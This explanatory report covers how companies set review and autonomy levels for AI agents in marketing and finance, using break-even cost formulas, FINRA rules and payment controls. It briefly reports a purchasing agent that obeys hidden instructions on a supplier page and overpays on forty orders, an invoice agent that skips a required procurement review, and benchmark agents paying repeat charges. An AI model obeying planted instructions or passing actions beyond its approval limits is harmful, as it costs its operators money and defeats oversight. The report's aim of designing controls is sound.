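# How risk tolerance differs between business functions, and where AI should be allowed to act without review

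## Error costs, risk tolerance and levels of AI autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, as well as producing text. A company that deploys one has to decide which actions a person must approve first. The agent's permitted autonomy is what it may do without approval. Business functions, such as marketing, finance, legal and compliance, often permit different levels of autonomy, even when they use the same underlying model.

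Suppose a retailer uses one agent both to write and publish search adverts and to read and pay suppliers' invoices. The retailer lets the adverts go out unchecked but requires an accountant to approve every payment, even though the agent may well make mistakes equally often in both jobs. The level of review depends on what a mistake costs and how easily someone can undo it, and neither depends on how capable the agent is. An advert with last week's price leads to some wasted clicks and a few refunds, and a marketer can take it down within a minute of noticing, whereas money sent to the wrong bank account may never be recovered.

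### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

People often confuse risk appetite with risk tolerance. Rittenberg and Martens (2012) distinguish them in *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, written for COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. They define risk appetite as the amount of risk, on a broad level, that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. Risk tolerance applies that appetite to one objective. It is the variation in results that the organisation will accept, preferably expressed in the units it already uses to measure the objective. One of their examples is a financial company that wants loan losses to stay within 0.25% of its loan portfolio and expects serious corrective action if they pass 0.28%.

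Management sets risk tolerances for each organisational or functional unit, so a company with one risk appetite can have many tolerances. The same paper describes an aerospace supplier with near-zero tolerance for product defects and regulatory breaches, low tolerance for late deliveries, and high tolerance for failed research projects.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), whose text is identical to the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines tolerance slightly differently, as the readiness to bear residual risk, which is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken steps to reduce it. This wording is more useful for AI agents because human review reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the company bears the consequences of any errors that reviewers miss.

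An accountant cannot tell from definitions alone whether to open the next invoice. Rittenberg and Martens concede that phrases like "low appetite" are vague and hard to implement, though they think some organisations manage with them. To turn a tolerance into a rule for a particular action, a company needs to decide who checks what and when, and then attach numbers to those decisions.

### Five roles for the user

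Engineers began grading automation long before there were AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) allowed the level to differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They made the cost of an action's consequences one criterion for deciding which functions to automate and how far. On their model, the retailer could fully automate reading invoices but hardly automate sending money at all.

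For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role that is left to the user, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*:

- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. The marketer writes the advert and asks for headline ideas.
- A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work. The marketer can comment on the campaign but may have no way to edit it directly.
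- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, so a very capable agent may have to ask for approval before each step while a weak one runs unattended on a narrow task. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, adapts these levels in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and many companies have their own scales.

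For a company deciding how much risk to accept, the biggest step on this scale is from approver to observer. An approver carries out prior review, in which a person approves an action before it takes effect. Prior review can stop a bad action, but only if the approver examines it properly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver level, and researchers have separately studied how much reviewers catch. Once the user is only an observer, the company can add at most sampling review, in which a person checks a selection of actions afterwards. Sampling review takes little staff time and delays nothing, but it cannot stop the actions it checks. It is worth having where someone can still reverse the action, or where finding one error prevents the next.

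### When prior review pays

In the simplest case, whether to review an agent's action before it is carried out depends on four quantities. The error rate, p, is the share of the agent's actions of a given kind that are wrong. The error cost, L, is the loss from one wrong action after the company has recovered what it can. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops. The review cost, c, is the cost of reviewing one action, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

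If nobody checks, the expected loss per action is

p × L.

If a reviewer checks every action first, the company pays c each time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. The expected cost per action is then

c + p × (1 − d) × L.

Review is the cheaper policy when this second amount is smaller than the first. Taking p × (1 − d) × L away from both sides leaves the condition

p × d × L > c.

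A check is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents is larger than its cost. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, c/(dL). The company should check each action before it takes effect only when the error rate is above this level, because below it checking costs more than it saves.

The following figures for the retailer's two jobs are invented. A check costs $10 in both jobs, and reviewers stop 80% of errors in both. A wrong advert costs $200, so checking breaks even at an error rate of 10/(0.8 × 200), or 6.25%. A wrong payment costs $50,000, so checking breaks even at 10/(0.8 × 50,000), or 0.025%, which is one payment in 4,000. If an agent gets 1% of each job wrong, checking is worth its cost for payments but not for adverts.

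| At an error rate of 1% | Advert | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Error cost | $200 | $50,000 |
| Break-even error rate | 6.25% | 0.025% |
| Expected loss per action without review | $2.00 | $500 |
| Expected cost per action with prior review | $10.40 | $110 |

Checking the adverts would cost the retailer five times as much as leaving them unchecked, while checking the payments would cost between a fifth and a quarter as much as leaving them unchecked. The retailer's policy is consistent because it chooses the cheaper option for both jobs. The decisions differ only because errors cost more in payments.

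An early version of this rule is C. K. Chow's reject rule of 1970, under which a classifier declines to decide when its confidence falls below a threshold set by the penalty for declining. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for an error, so the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. This is the break-even rate when the reviewer catches every error. In manufacturing, W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 that a factory should inspect either all incoming parts or none, depending on whether the share of bad parts is above or below the cost of one inspection divided by the cost of one bad part getting through. According to Baudin (2017), Deming thought acceptance sampling, the usual compromise, was a waste of money.

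Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version of this rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when the probability that a field is correct falls below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Setting r equal to p(1 − d) gives the rule above. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best for fields whose errors have different consequences. The same argument applies to using one threshold for all of a company's departments.

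Two of the four quantities are harder to estimate than they look. One is the review cost. The retailer's accountant has other work, which waits while she reviews each invoice. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by adding the extra waiting that each minute of review causes to the review cost. Review is then worthwhile only above a threshold of error risk, and the threshold is higher for a busier reviewer. A finance team may therefore have good reason to check less at the end of the quarter than in a quiet week.

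The other is the error rate, which a company can learn only by checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that to be 95% confident an agent's error rate is below some limit, a company must audit roughly 3 divided by that limit in cases and find no errors. This comes to about 48 cases for the adverts, which a marketer could check in an afternoon, and about 12,000 for the payments. A retailer that pays 500 invoices a month would need two years of error-free results before it could drop the approvals, and a new version of the model would arguably restart the count. Lonkar makes the same calculation for a limit of 0.1% and gets about 2,995 cases, but adds that the true requirement is often higher because invoices from one supplier resemble each other and do not count as independent tests. A function with expensive errors therefore has a stricter limit and must wait far longer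 for evidence that an agent meets it.

Guessing the error rate instead is risky, especially if the guess is too low. Lijo models a worker who spends longer checking a draft the more errors she expects in it. If finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per task, including the time someone spends dealing with the errors she let through. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7 minutes. (Both figures assume an error rate well above break-even.) Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than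 none. The experiment used one model with explicit costs in its prompt, so it isn't evidence about accountants, but it does show that a sensible checking policy can fail badly when only the error rate it uses is wrong.

### When review is not enough

Under the rule, prior review of payments is worthwhile at a 1% error rate because it saves the retailer a lot of money, but the remaining loss may still be unacceptable. The reviewer misses one error in five, so the expected loss after review, p(1 − d)L, is $100 per payment. At 500 payments a month, the expected loss is $50,000, equivalent to one lost payment every month.

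Suppose the finance department's risk tolerance is an expected loss of at most $20 per payment. If the agent's error rate is below 0.025%, it can pay without review. Between 0.025% and 0.2%, it can pay with prior review. Above 0.2%, even reviewed payments lose more than $20 on average, so the department should not delegate them to the agent. ISO calls this risk avoidance, an informed decision to stay out of an activity. Adverts would rarely need to be withheld from the agent, because it would have to get half of them wrong before reviewed adverts lost an average of $20 each.

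Refusing to delegate makes sense only if the alternative is better, and clerks also sometimes pay the wrong people. Limiting the size of the action often costs less than refusing to delegate. If the agent may pay only sums under $500, and an error can cost no more than the sum paid, the break-even error rate is at least 2.5%. An agent with a 1% error rate could make those payments without review, at an expected loss of $5 or less per payment. "Payments" and "finance" are therefore too broad to serve as policy categories.

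Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find a similar set of three outcomes in a model of a single worker, who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The value of delegating in the model rises or falls linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is almost always all or nothing, and a tiny change in the worker's skill at checking can change which of the three is best. Two departments with nearly identical numbers may therefore correctly choose opposite policies.

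### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts the errors that a reviewer stops but not the good work that a reviewer wrongly blocks. Lonkar wants evaluators to count both the correct outputs that a reviewer needlessly changed and the errors that a reviewer missed. Suppose the marketer who checks adverts wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones, and each would have earned $100 of profit. That adds nearly $5 to the cost of each check and raises the break-even rate from 6.25% to about 9.1%. In functions where delay makes output less valuable, this cost can easily exceed the reviewer's wages.

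Average error costs can also hide rare, large losses. The advert error that averages $200 might cost $200 every time, or it might cost $100 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $100,000 in the remaining one, when the advert makes an illegal health claim or insults a large part of the public. The averages are almost the same, so the rule gives the same answer. But a company that could not survive the rare case, or a manager who would lose her job over it, has good reason to treat the two differently. The usual remedy is to split the category again and send any advert that mentions health to a person for review.

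The rule's most serious omission for AI agents is probably repetition. It treats each action as independent, but an agent that has misread something will keep misreading it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on the law and economics of the subject, describes an invented case of a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. A clerk who misread one page would have made one bad order. Because the limit applied only to individual orders, the agent's total spending could have reached 2 million rupees.

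The book puts this into a formula. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action (p × L in the notation used so far). The cost per action is

c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa),

where β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the best policy is all or nothing, as with Deming's parts. If β is positive and h is smaller than c, the best unreviewed share is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of everything. With β at 1.5 and the expected harm at 30% of the review cost, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. At 80% of the review cost it should leave only 8%, although each action taken singly would still not justify a check. Nobody has estimated β for a real deployment, as the book admits, and the formula assumes that reviewers catch everything, so the percentages are illustrations.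 But the shape of the result gives sampling review a justification that the simple rule denies it. A reviewer who looks at every fifth order is unlikely to let the same mistake through forty times.

### Three reasons why functions differ

The retailer's two policies differ because the errors cost different amounts. A real finance department may be stricter than a marketing department for two other reasons, each of which calls for a different response.

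Departments may set different approval policies because their managers have different attitudes to risk. ISO defines risk attitude as an organisation's approach to taking risk or turning away from it, but individual managers have attitudes too. A finance manager who has had to explain a fraudulent payment to the board may treat a $50,000 loss as if it were $100,000, which halves her break-even rate to 0.0125%. Her approval policy would be the same if errors cost her department twice as much, so nobody can infer her attitude from the policy alone. An apparent attitude to risk may also be a mistake about costs. Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines were cheaper than compliance. It seemed to have a large appetite for regulatory risk, but it had not understood that the government could shut it down.

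The remaining explanation is that someone else bears the loss. Suppose a misleading advert costs the retailer $200 and its customers another $2,000. The marketing department, which counts only the $200, will publish without checking as long as fewer than 6.25% of adverts are wrong. If the customers' losses are included, the break-even rate is about 0.57%. Between those two rates, skipping the check benefits the department at the customers' expense. The same thing happens inside companies when marketing saves time by skipping checks and the legal department answers the complaints. Lijo notes that the loss from an undetected error often falls on someone other than the person who skipped the check. In the model by Huang and colleagues, delegation can leave the worker better off and the employer worse off, even if no one is lazy or irrational. In their worked example, the worker loses 6 units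 from a failed task and the institution loses 12.

If errors cost different amounts in different business functions, the functions should allow AI different levels of autonomy, and a company that imposed one level on all of them would lose money. If managers differ in their attitudes to risk, the board should settle the difference, since a statement of risk appetite exists to stop each manager from applying her own. Where people outside the company bear the loss, the company has little reason to correct itself, and the standard remedies are liability and regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats some legal duties as fixed constraints, so certain decisions with legal effect on a person must always be reviewed, whatever the review costs.

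A rough way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether permission depends on the action or the department. If error cost is what matters, marketing would require a person to approve a $50,000 purchase of television time, and finance would let an agent reimburse a $12 taxi fare. If finance insists on approving the taxi fare and marketing lets an agent buy the television time without review, the cause is more likely to be the managers' attitudes or whose budget takes the loss.

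## Marketing: automated advertising and communications that need approval

Advertisers already let software spend large sums without anyone approving each decision. Meta's suite of automated campaign tools, Advantage+, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

### How an automated campaign runs

Suppose the retailer wants to sell winter coats through Meta. A marketer sets a goal and a budget and uploads some photographs and text. Stacker's *Meta Ads AI* (2026), an article by the marketing agency WebFX, lists tools that then generate versions of the advert, choose who sees them and where, and divide the budget. As clicks and sales come in, the system moves money towards the versions that sell more coats. Meta's developer guide, *Advantage+ app campaigns*, contrasts these machine-learning adjustments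 with the manual adjustments of an ordinary campaign. The marketer sets some limits in advance but otherwise does little more than observe.

Meta is also automating more of the creative work. In June 2026 it gave selected advertisers a tool that identifies successful adverts, then generates and tests new ones based on them (Hutchinson, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, 2026). Meta described the tool as a shared space for creative and media teams, so people could still choose what to publish.

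The limits a marketer sets may be looser than she thinks. PPC Land reports that since October 2025, a default setting has allowed up to 5% of a campaign's budget to go to each placement the advertiser has excluded, which is up to $500 per placement on a $10,000 campaign. The default expanded what the system may do without approval, and an advertiser who overlooked it would have accepted the change unknowingly.

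### Why a poor advert usually costs little

*Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) uses the example of display campaigns in which an advert cost about 9.4 cents per person. At that rate, showing a useless advert to 10,000 people would waste about $940. Clicks also arrive quickly, so the marketer or the system can soon replace an advert that isn't working.

Feit and Berman ask how much testing is worth doing when errors cost this little money. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to two random groups, then gives everyone else the version that did better. The conventional method for sizing the groups, which comes from scientific research, limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, usually to 5%, and sets a minimum chance, usually 80%, of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. Feit and Berman instead choose the group size that earns the most money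 over the test and the period after it.

Researchers used 2,101 past website tests to estimate how much two versions of a page tend to differ, and then planned a test for a site expecting 100,000 visitors. They did the same for a company deciding whether to show display adverts to a million people. For the display adverts, the conventional formula gave a sample size of 4.8 million people per group, more than the whole audience, so the table uses a version corrected for audience size.

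| Test plan | People per group | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, conventional | 18,468 | 3.6% | 69,060 clicks |
| Website, profit-maximising | 2,284 | 10.0% | 69,536 clicks |
| Display adverts, conventional (corrected) | 452,673 | 1.1% | $10.6 million in sales |
| Display adverts, profit-maximising | 11,391 | 6.9% | $12.7 million in sales |

The profit-maximising website test picks the worse page nearly three times as often as the conventional test, but it still yields 476 more clicks. The conventional test uses 36,936 visitors, half of whom see the worse page, and leaves about 63,000 to see the chosen page. The profit-maximising test is smaller and leaves about 95,000. Its wrong choices happen mostly when the two pages are almost equally good, so they lose few clicks. A marketer who knew the better page from the start could expect only 157 more clicks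 than this test yields.

If the company has no reason to favour either version beforehand, the best size for each group is

n = √[ (N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)² ] − ¾(s/σ)²,

where N is the total audience, s is how much individual responses vary and σ is how much the true averages of different versions vary. For a large audience, n is roughly half the square root of N multiplied by s/σ, so a company with four times the audience needs a test only about twice as large. The conventional size takes no account of N. It treats every wrong choice as equally bad, whether it costs three clicks or three thousand.

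These figures are expected values from a statistical model, not revenue from live campaigns, and they depend on estimates from past tests. They also assume that switching to the winner costs nothing. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) considers changes that cost money to implement, where a false winner wastes the investment. In its simulations, when 80% of the tested changes had no effect, up to half of the apparent winners at the usual 5% threshold were false unless the analyst corrected for running many tests. Rebuilding a checkout page therefore deserves stronger evidence than swapping one photograph of a coat for another, which costs almost nothing.

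A company can apply this reasoning and still use significance tests, but it is a mistake to use a 5% threshold for all of them. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) proves that there is always a significance threshold that gives the profit-maximising decision.

### Errors that a click rate does not reveal

A test picks whichever version scores best on the chosen measure. If one version of the coat advert falsely claims that the coat is waterproof, it may well get the most clicks, and the system will then move the budget towards it. A larger test would only pick the false advert more reliably. The retailer learns of the problem weeks later, when customers return their coats, and some customers never complain. Automated testing therefore limits the harm from poor adverts but can increase the harm from misleading ones, because it shows them to more people.

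How often AI errors reach the public is uncertain. NP Digital, a marketing agency, surveyed 565 American digital marketers, and 36.5% said that inaccurate AI-generated content had gone live, according to Marketing News Canada's *AI Errors Are Reaching the Public More Often Than Marketers Realize*. More than 70% spent between one and five hours a week checking AI output. NP Digital sells marketing services, so it has an interest in finding that AI needs expert supervision. A company also cannot use the 36.5% as an error rate, because it is a share of marketers, not of content. Someone who published one wrong sentence among 5,000 counts the same as someone who publishes errors every day.

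Withdrawing an advert doesn't always end the damage. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands took down an AI-generated Christmas film within days of releasing it, after viewers ridiculed it online, BBC News reported. By then other people had copied the film and news sites had covered it. Professionals had made the film for a company that chose to release it, so it had been reviewed. A reviewer can like an advert that the public hates, so even careful review may catch few errors of this kind.

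### When the law requires approval first

Marketing is much less free to skip review when it sells investments. FINRA, the industry body that regulates American broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, sets rules for what they may tell investors. The text of the main rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, divides written communications into three categories:

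- A retail communication reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A principal, who is a supervisor with the relevant registration, must approve it before the firm uses it.
- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. The firm must supervise it but needn't have a principal approve each item first.
- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as government bodies and large employee benefit plans. The firm writes its own review procedures. If these don't require review before use, it must train its staff and check that they follow the procedures.

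Some retail communications are exempt from prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums and material that neither makes a recommendation nor promotes the firm's products or services. The firm supervises these as it does correspondence.

The categories depend on how many people could be misled, how well they can judge what they read and whether the firm is trying to sell them something. The same ban on false or misleading statements applies to all three. A letter may go to 25 customers without a principal's approval but needs approval to go to 26, even though it is just as likely to contain a mistake. A larger audience increases the total harm a mistake could do, much of it to investors rather than the firm, while the effort of reviewing the letter stays the same.

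The rule has changed once in 2026 and may soon change again. In October the Securities and Exchange Commission approved an amendment that lets firms show projected returns under certain conditions (Almazora, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, 2026). Firms generally still cannot show these projections to a mass audience. The amendment does not change the approval requirement.

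FINRA proposes a bigger change in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026), which would let each firm decide which retail communications a principal must approve in advance. Firms would consider eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the communication, the use of performance data and any history of problems. One reason for the proposal is the speed and volume of AI-generated communications. Some commenters also told FINRA that mandatory approval by a principal fits badly with using AI to review communications. Firms would remain fully responsible for what they publish and could still approve everything in advance.

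FINRA's figures suggest that principals often approve noncompliant communications, so their approval isn't proof of compliance. Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, and a principal has to approve each one before it is filed. FINRA's staff judged 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use between 2023 and 2025 to be noncompliant, and 24% of the 4,501 filed before first use. These figures don't show what share of noncompliant drafts principals catch, because they leave out the drafts that principals rejected. A noncompliant advert also hasn't necessarily harmed anyone.

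First-year firms account for most of the 24% noncompliance rate. They filed 1,295 of the 4,501 communications, and 69% of theirs were noncompliant. Without them, the rate falls to about 6%. This supports FINRA's plan to make review depend partly on experience and past record. It weakens the case for another proposal in the notice, which would let firms file certain fund rankings after publication instead of before. FINRA calls the 13% noncompliance rate for these rankings relatively low compared with the 24%, but it is higher than the 10% rate for communications that firms already file after publication.

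Correction is also much slower here than in ordinary advertising. If a firm files an advert ten business days after first using it, and FINRA's review takes 15 business days, the average in 2025, the advert will have been in circulation for five weeks by the end of the review. Investors may have bought the product by then, and the firm could not have detected the problem from the click rate.

### Reviewing the template instead of the message

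AI makes it harder to decide what counts as one communication. FINRA has told firms that what a chatbot writes could fall into any of the three categories, depending on its nature. If an AI system writes a slightly different investment advert for every viewer, each advert reaches one person and looks like correspondence. But the same instructions produce all the adverts, so a mistake in those instructions could mislead as many people as a television advert.

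Whether a review is worth its cost can depend on whether it covers one email or the template behind all of them. Suppose the retailer emails 100,000 customers about a sale, and a wrong email does $0.50 of harm to each person who receives it. As before, a check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. Checking a single email prevents at most $0.40 of harm, so it isn't worth $10. But if all the emails come from one template, a wrong template does $50,000 of harm, and checking it is worth $10 whenever the chance of an error is above 0.025%. That is the same break-even rate as for the retailer's $50,000 payments.

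The expected loss may be the same whether 100,000 emails use one template or an AI agent writes each one separately. If the template has a 1% chance of an error that would cause $50,000 of harm, the expected loss is $500. If the agent gets 1% of the separate emails wrong, 1,000 customers each suffer $0.50 of harm, which is also $500. But one $10 check of the template reduces the expected loss to $100, while checking every separate email would cost $1 million to save the same $400.

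Under FINRA's rule, a firm needn't file a new retail communication if it is based on a template the firm has already filed and the changes are limited to newer statistics and certain factual text. The exemption covers only filing, so a principal may still have to approve the new version. That caution is reasonable because a correct template can still produce wrong messages. If the retailer's price list is out of date, for example, every customer will get the wrong price, so someone should check the data as well as the wording.

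When an agent writes each email from scratch, its instructions and data take the place of a template. A marketer can review those and then read a few finished emails before the rest go out. If a faulty instruction has spoiled half of the emails, a marketer who reads five at random has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one bad one. Reading five would cost $50. A sample that small would probably miss an error that affects one email in a thousand, but at $0.50 each, those errors would do only $50 of harm in total.

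The retailer can also send the first 1,000 emails and wait a day before sending the rest. If customers report a problem in that time, the harm is at most $500 instead of $50,000. This works for a broken link or a wrong price, which people notice at once, but does little for a misleading claim about an investment, which may go unnoticed for years.

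## Finance: payments, payroll and closing the accounts

Finance departments limited what employees could do without approval long before AI agents arrived. At the retailer, a clerk might pay invoices of up to $1,000 herself, but need her manager's approval for those up to $25,000 and the finance director's for anything larger. These limits reserve senior people's time for the payments that could lose the most money.

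Another old control, separation of duties, splits a transaction between people. The employee who adds a supplier to the payment system cannot also approve payments to that supplier, so nobody can invent a supplier and pay it without an accomplice. The second person can also catch the first person's mistakes.

Accounts have a separate tolerance for error, called materiality. A misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person relying on the accounts would consider it important. Companies don't have to apply US accounting standards to immaterial items, so a finance department that requires approval for every large payment may still accept small errors in its books.

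Approval limits and separation of duties carry over to AI agents fairly directly. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking transactions against a company's rules. In one example, a purchasing agent may pay approved cloud-computing suppliers up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. The agent's ordinary login lets it review invoices and propose payments but not make them. Before a payment of $3,800, the system checks the details against the agent's authority, reserves part of its allowance and issues a permission that works only once. In another example, a file of bank transfers needs two approvers. The system releases nothing until both have approved exactly the same version, so nobody can change an account number between approvals.

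A limit that exists only in an agent's written instructions is much weaker than one the payment system enforces. *TRACE* (2026), which traces agents' errors to their causes, describes an agent processing a $45,000 consulting invoice. Company policy required the procurement department to review anything above $25,000, but the agent was following an old procedure with a higher limit. The supplier's record also had a flag requiring procurement review, and the purchase order showed that approval as pending. The agent's instructions didn't mention the flag, so the agent ignored it, matched the amounts and passed the invoice. A payment system that enforced the current limit would have stopped the invoice regardless of the agent's instructions.

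### Where to set an approval limit

A company can turn the break-even rule into a limit in dollars. Let A be the amount of a payment and f the share of it that the company would never get back if the payment were wrong. The error cost L is then f × A, and prior review is worthwhile when

A > c / (p × d × f).

Suppose the retailer's agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, a reviewer stops 80% of the wrong ones and each check costs $10. If the retailer loses the full amount of every wrong payment (f = 1), review saves more than it costs on payments above 10/(0.005 × 0.8), or $2,500. If the retailer can recover 90% of the money (f = 0.1), the threshold rises to $25,000.

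How much a company can recover depends on the kind of error. A regular supplier will usually refund a duplicate payment or deduct it from the next invoice, whereas a fraudster will not. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, includes sellers who are entirely genuine and deliver a real service but charge 30% above their own listed price. With the same invented figures, the limits would be:

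| If every wrong payment were | Share lost | Approval limit |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer to a fraudster | 100% | $2,500 |
| A payment with 30% of it overcharged and never refunded | 30% | about $8,300 |
| A duplicate, with 90% recovered | 10% | $25,000 |

In a real finance department, some wrong payments go to fraudsters and others are duplicates. If the retailer's were split evenly between the two, the average share lost would be 55% and the limit about $4,500. Separate limits would work better than a single limit based on this average, because payments to a bank account that a supplier has only just provided are much more likely to be fraudulent. At an error rate of 10% with nothing recovered, the limit for those payments would be $125. An agent should also have a lower limit on payment systems where nobody can reverse a settled payment, such as those that *Agentic Commerce Bench* covers,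 than on systems where a bank might recall it.

### Why payments also need a cumulative cap

Suppose the agent may pay up to $2,500 without approval, and a fraudulent supplier sends it 20 invoices for $2,400 each instead of one for $48,000. An accountant would have checked the single invoice but sees none of the smaller ones, so the retailer loses $48,000. Losses can also add up this way without fraud, as they did when the purchasing agent overpaid on forty orders that were each within its limit.

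Splitting would do no harm if the errors were independent. Twenty unrelated payments of $2,400, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, have an expected loss of $240. Checking them all would cost $200, plus $48 in expected losses from errors the reviewer misses, so leaving them unchecked is slightly cheaper. But when 20 invoices come from one supplier and are either all genuine or all fraudulent, a single $10 check covers all of them. The retailer should apply the limit to the total it has paid that supplier since someone last checked. The second invoice would then take the total to $4,800 and trigger a review. If the reviewer spots the fraud, the loss is limited to the first $2,400.

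A cap on the agent's total spending limits the loss if a fraudster uses 20 supplier names or one faulty instruction affects payments to every supplier. A running total for each supplier would miss both problems. The purchasing agent in *Provable Compliance* can make five maximum-size payments before it uses up its monthly allowance, so the company can lose at most $25,000 a month, even if every payment is wrong. The right period for a cap depends on how soon someone would notice a problem. If an accountant reviews payments every Friday, a weekly cap makes more sense than a monthly one. An agent that reaches its cap should ask for more rather than stop, or honest suppliers will go unpaid at the end of every busy month.

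### Errors too small for any limit

Many of the mistakes agents make with money are far too small to reach an approval limit. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models tiny budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks. Of the 960 attempts, 175 failed, and 119 of those included a payment or budget error. The most common failures were paying twice and paying more than the listed price, which occurred in 55 attempts each. When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 cases.

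Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, paid all nine. In one task the repeat charge was a tenth of a cent. No accountant would review a payment that small, but an agent that makes thousands of purchases a day could waste a lot of money by paying repeat charges.

Software can check payments more cheaply by comparing each invoice with past receipts and each quote with the price list, which Chen and colleagues recommend doing before every payment. If an automatic check costs one cent and catches the same 80% of errors as the accountant, the formula puts its limit at $2.50 instead of $2,500. The software won't detect that a plausible new supplier is fake, so the accountant still needs to check payments above $2,500.

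Three models (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. This result is impressive, but a finance department needs more evidence. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a probable upper limit on the error rate, which for 80 cases is 3.75%. At that rate, the retailer's approval limit would be about $333. To justify a limit of $2,500, it would need about 600 error-free payments, preferably its own, because its invoices are very different from test requests to buy a stock quote for a fraction of a cent.

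### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Payroll suits a tight cap because the company knows roughly what the total should be before the month begins. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. The agent calculates gross and net pay and compulsory government contributions, validates expense claims, cross-checks account details and then pays the salaries.

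Before each pay cycle, the human resources director issues the agent a digital mandate for that cycle only. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, and the limits and eligible categories for expenses. It also caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware, checks every action against the mandate before it happens. It blocks anything outside the mandate and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter. Salary figures and bank details stay inside this environment. The agent sees only reference codes for employees, so a malicious message cannot trick it into revealing their salaries or bank details.

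The director approves the mandate instead of each payment, much as a marketer might approve a template instead of each email. This prior review takes very little effort per payment, but it catches only some errors. Suppose base salaries total $400,000 and a 5% margin sets the ceiling at $420,000. If the agent adds a zero to a $5,000 salary, the total rises by $45,000 and the hardware blocks the transfer. If it pays $5,500 instead of $5,000, the transfer goes through. A transfer that overpays one employee by $10,000 and underpays another by the same amount also goes through, unless another check catches it. If the director enters the wrong contribution rate, the hardware will enforce it for everybody.

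A ceiling also doesn't prevent underpayment, where the employee bears the loss. The employee will probably notice on payday, and the company can correct the error within days, so reviewing afterwards may be enough. But a small overpayment may last for years because the person best placed to notice it has no reason to complain. IMDA's case study describes the controls but gives no error rates, so we don't know how often the ceiling has stopped a real mistake.

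### Why 5% is not a safe limit for the accounts

Some companies and auditors used to assume that a misstatement of less than 5% was immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepted 5% as a first step but said that relying solely on that or any other percentage had no basis in accounting literature or the law.

The staff's main objection is that investors care about more than the size of a misstatement. Suppose the retailer's bank can demand its loan back if annual profit falls below $1 million. The retailer reports $1,020,000, but the true figure is $990,000. The misstatement is only about 3%, but it hides the bank's right to call in the loan. The staff list other small misstatements that may be material, such as those that hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, earn managers a bonus or conceal an unlawful transaction.

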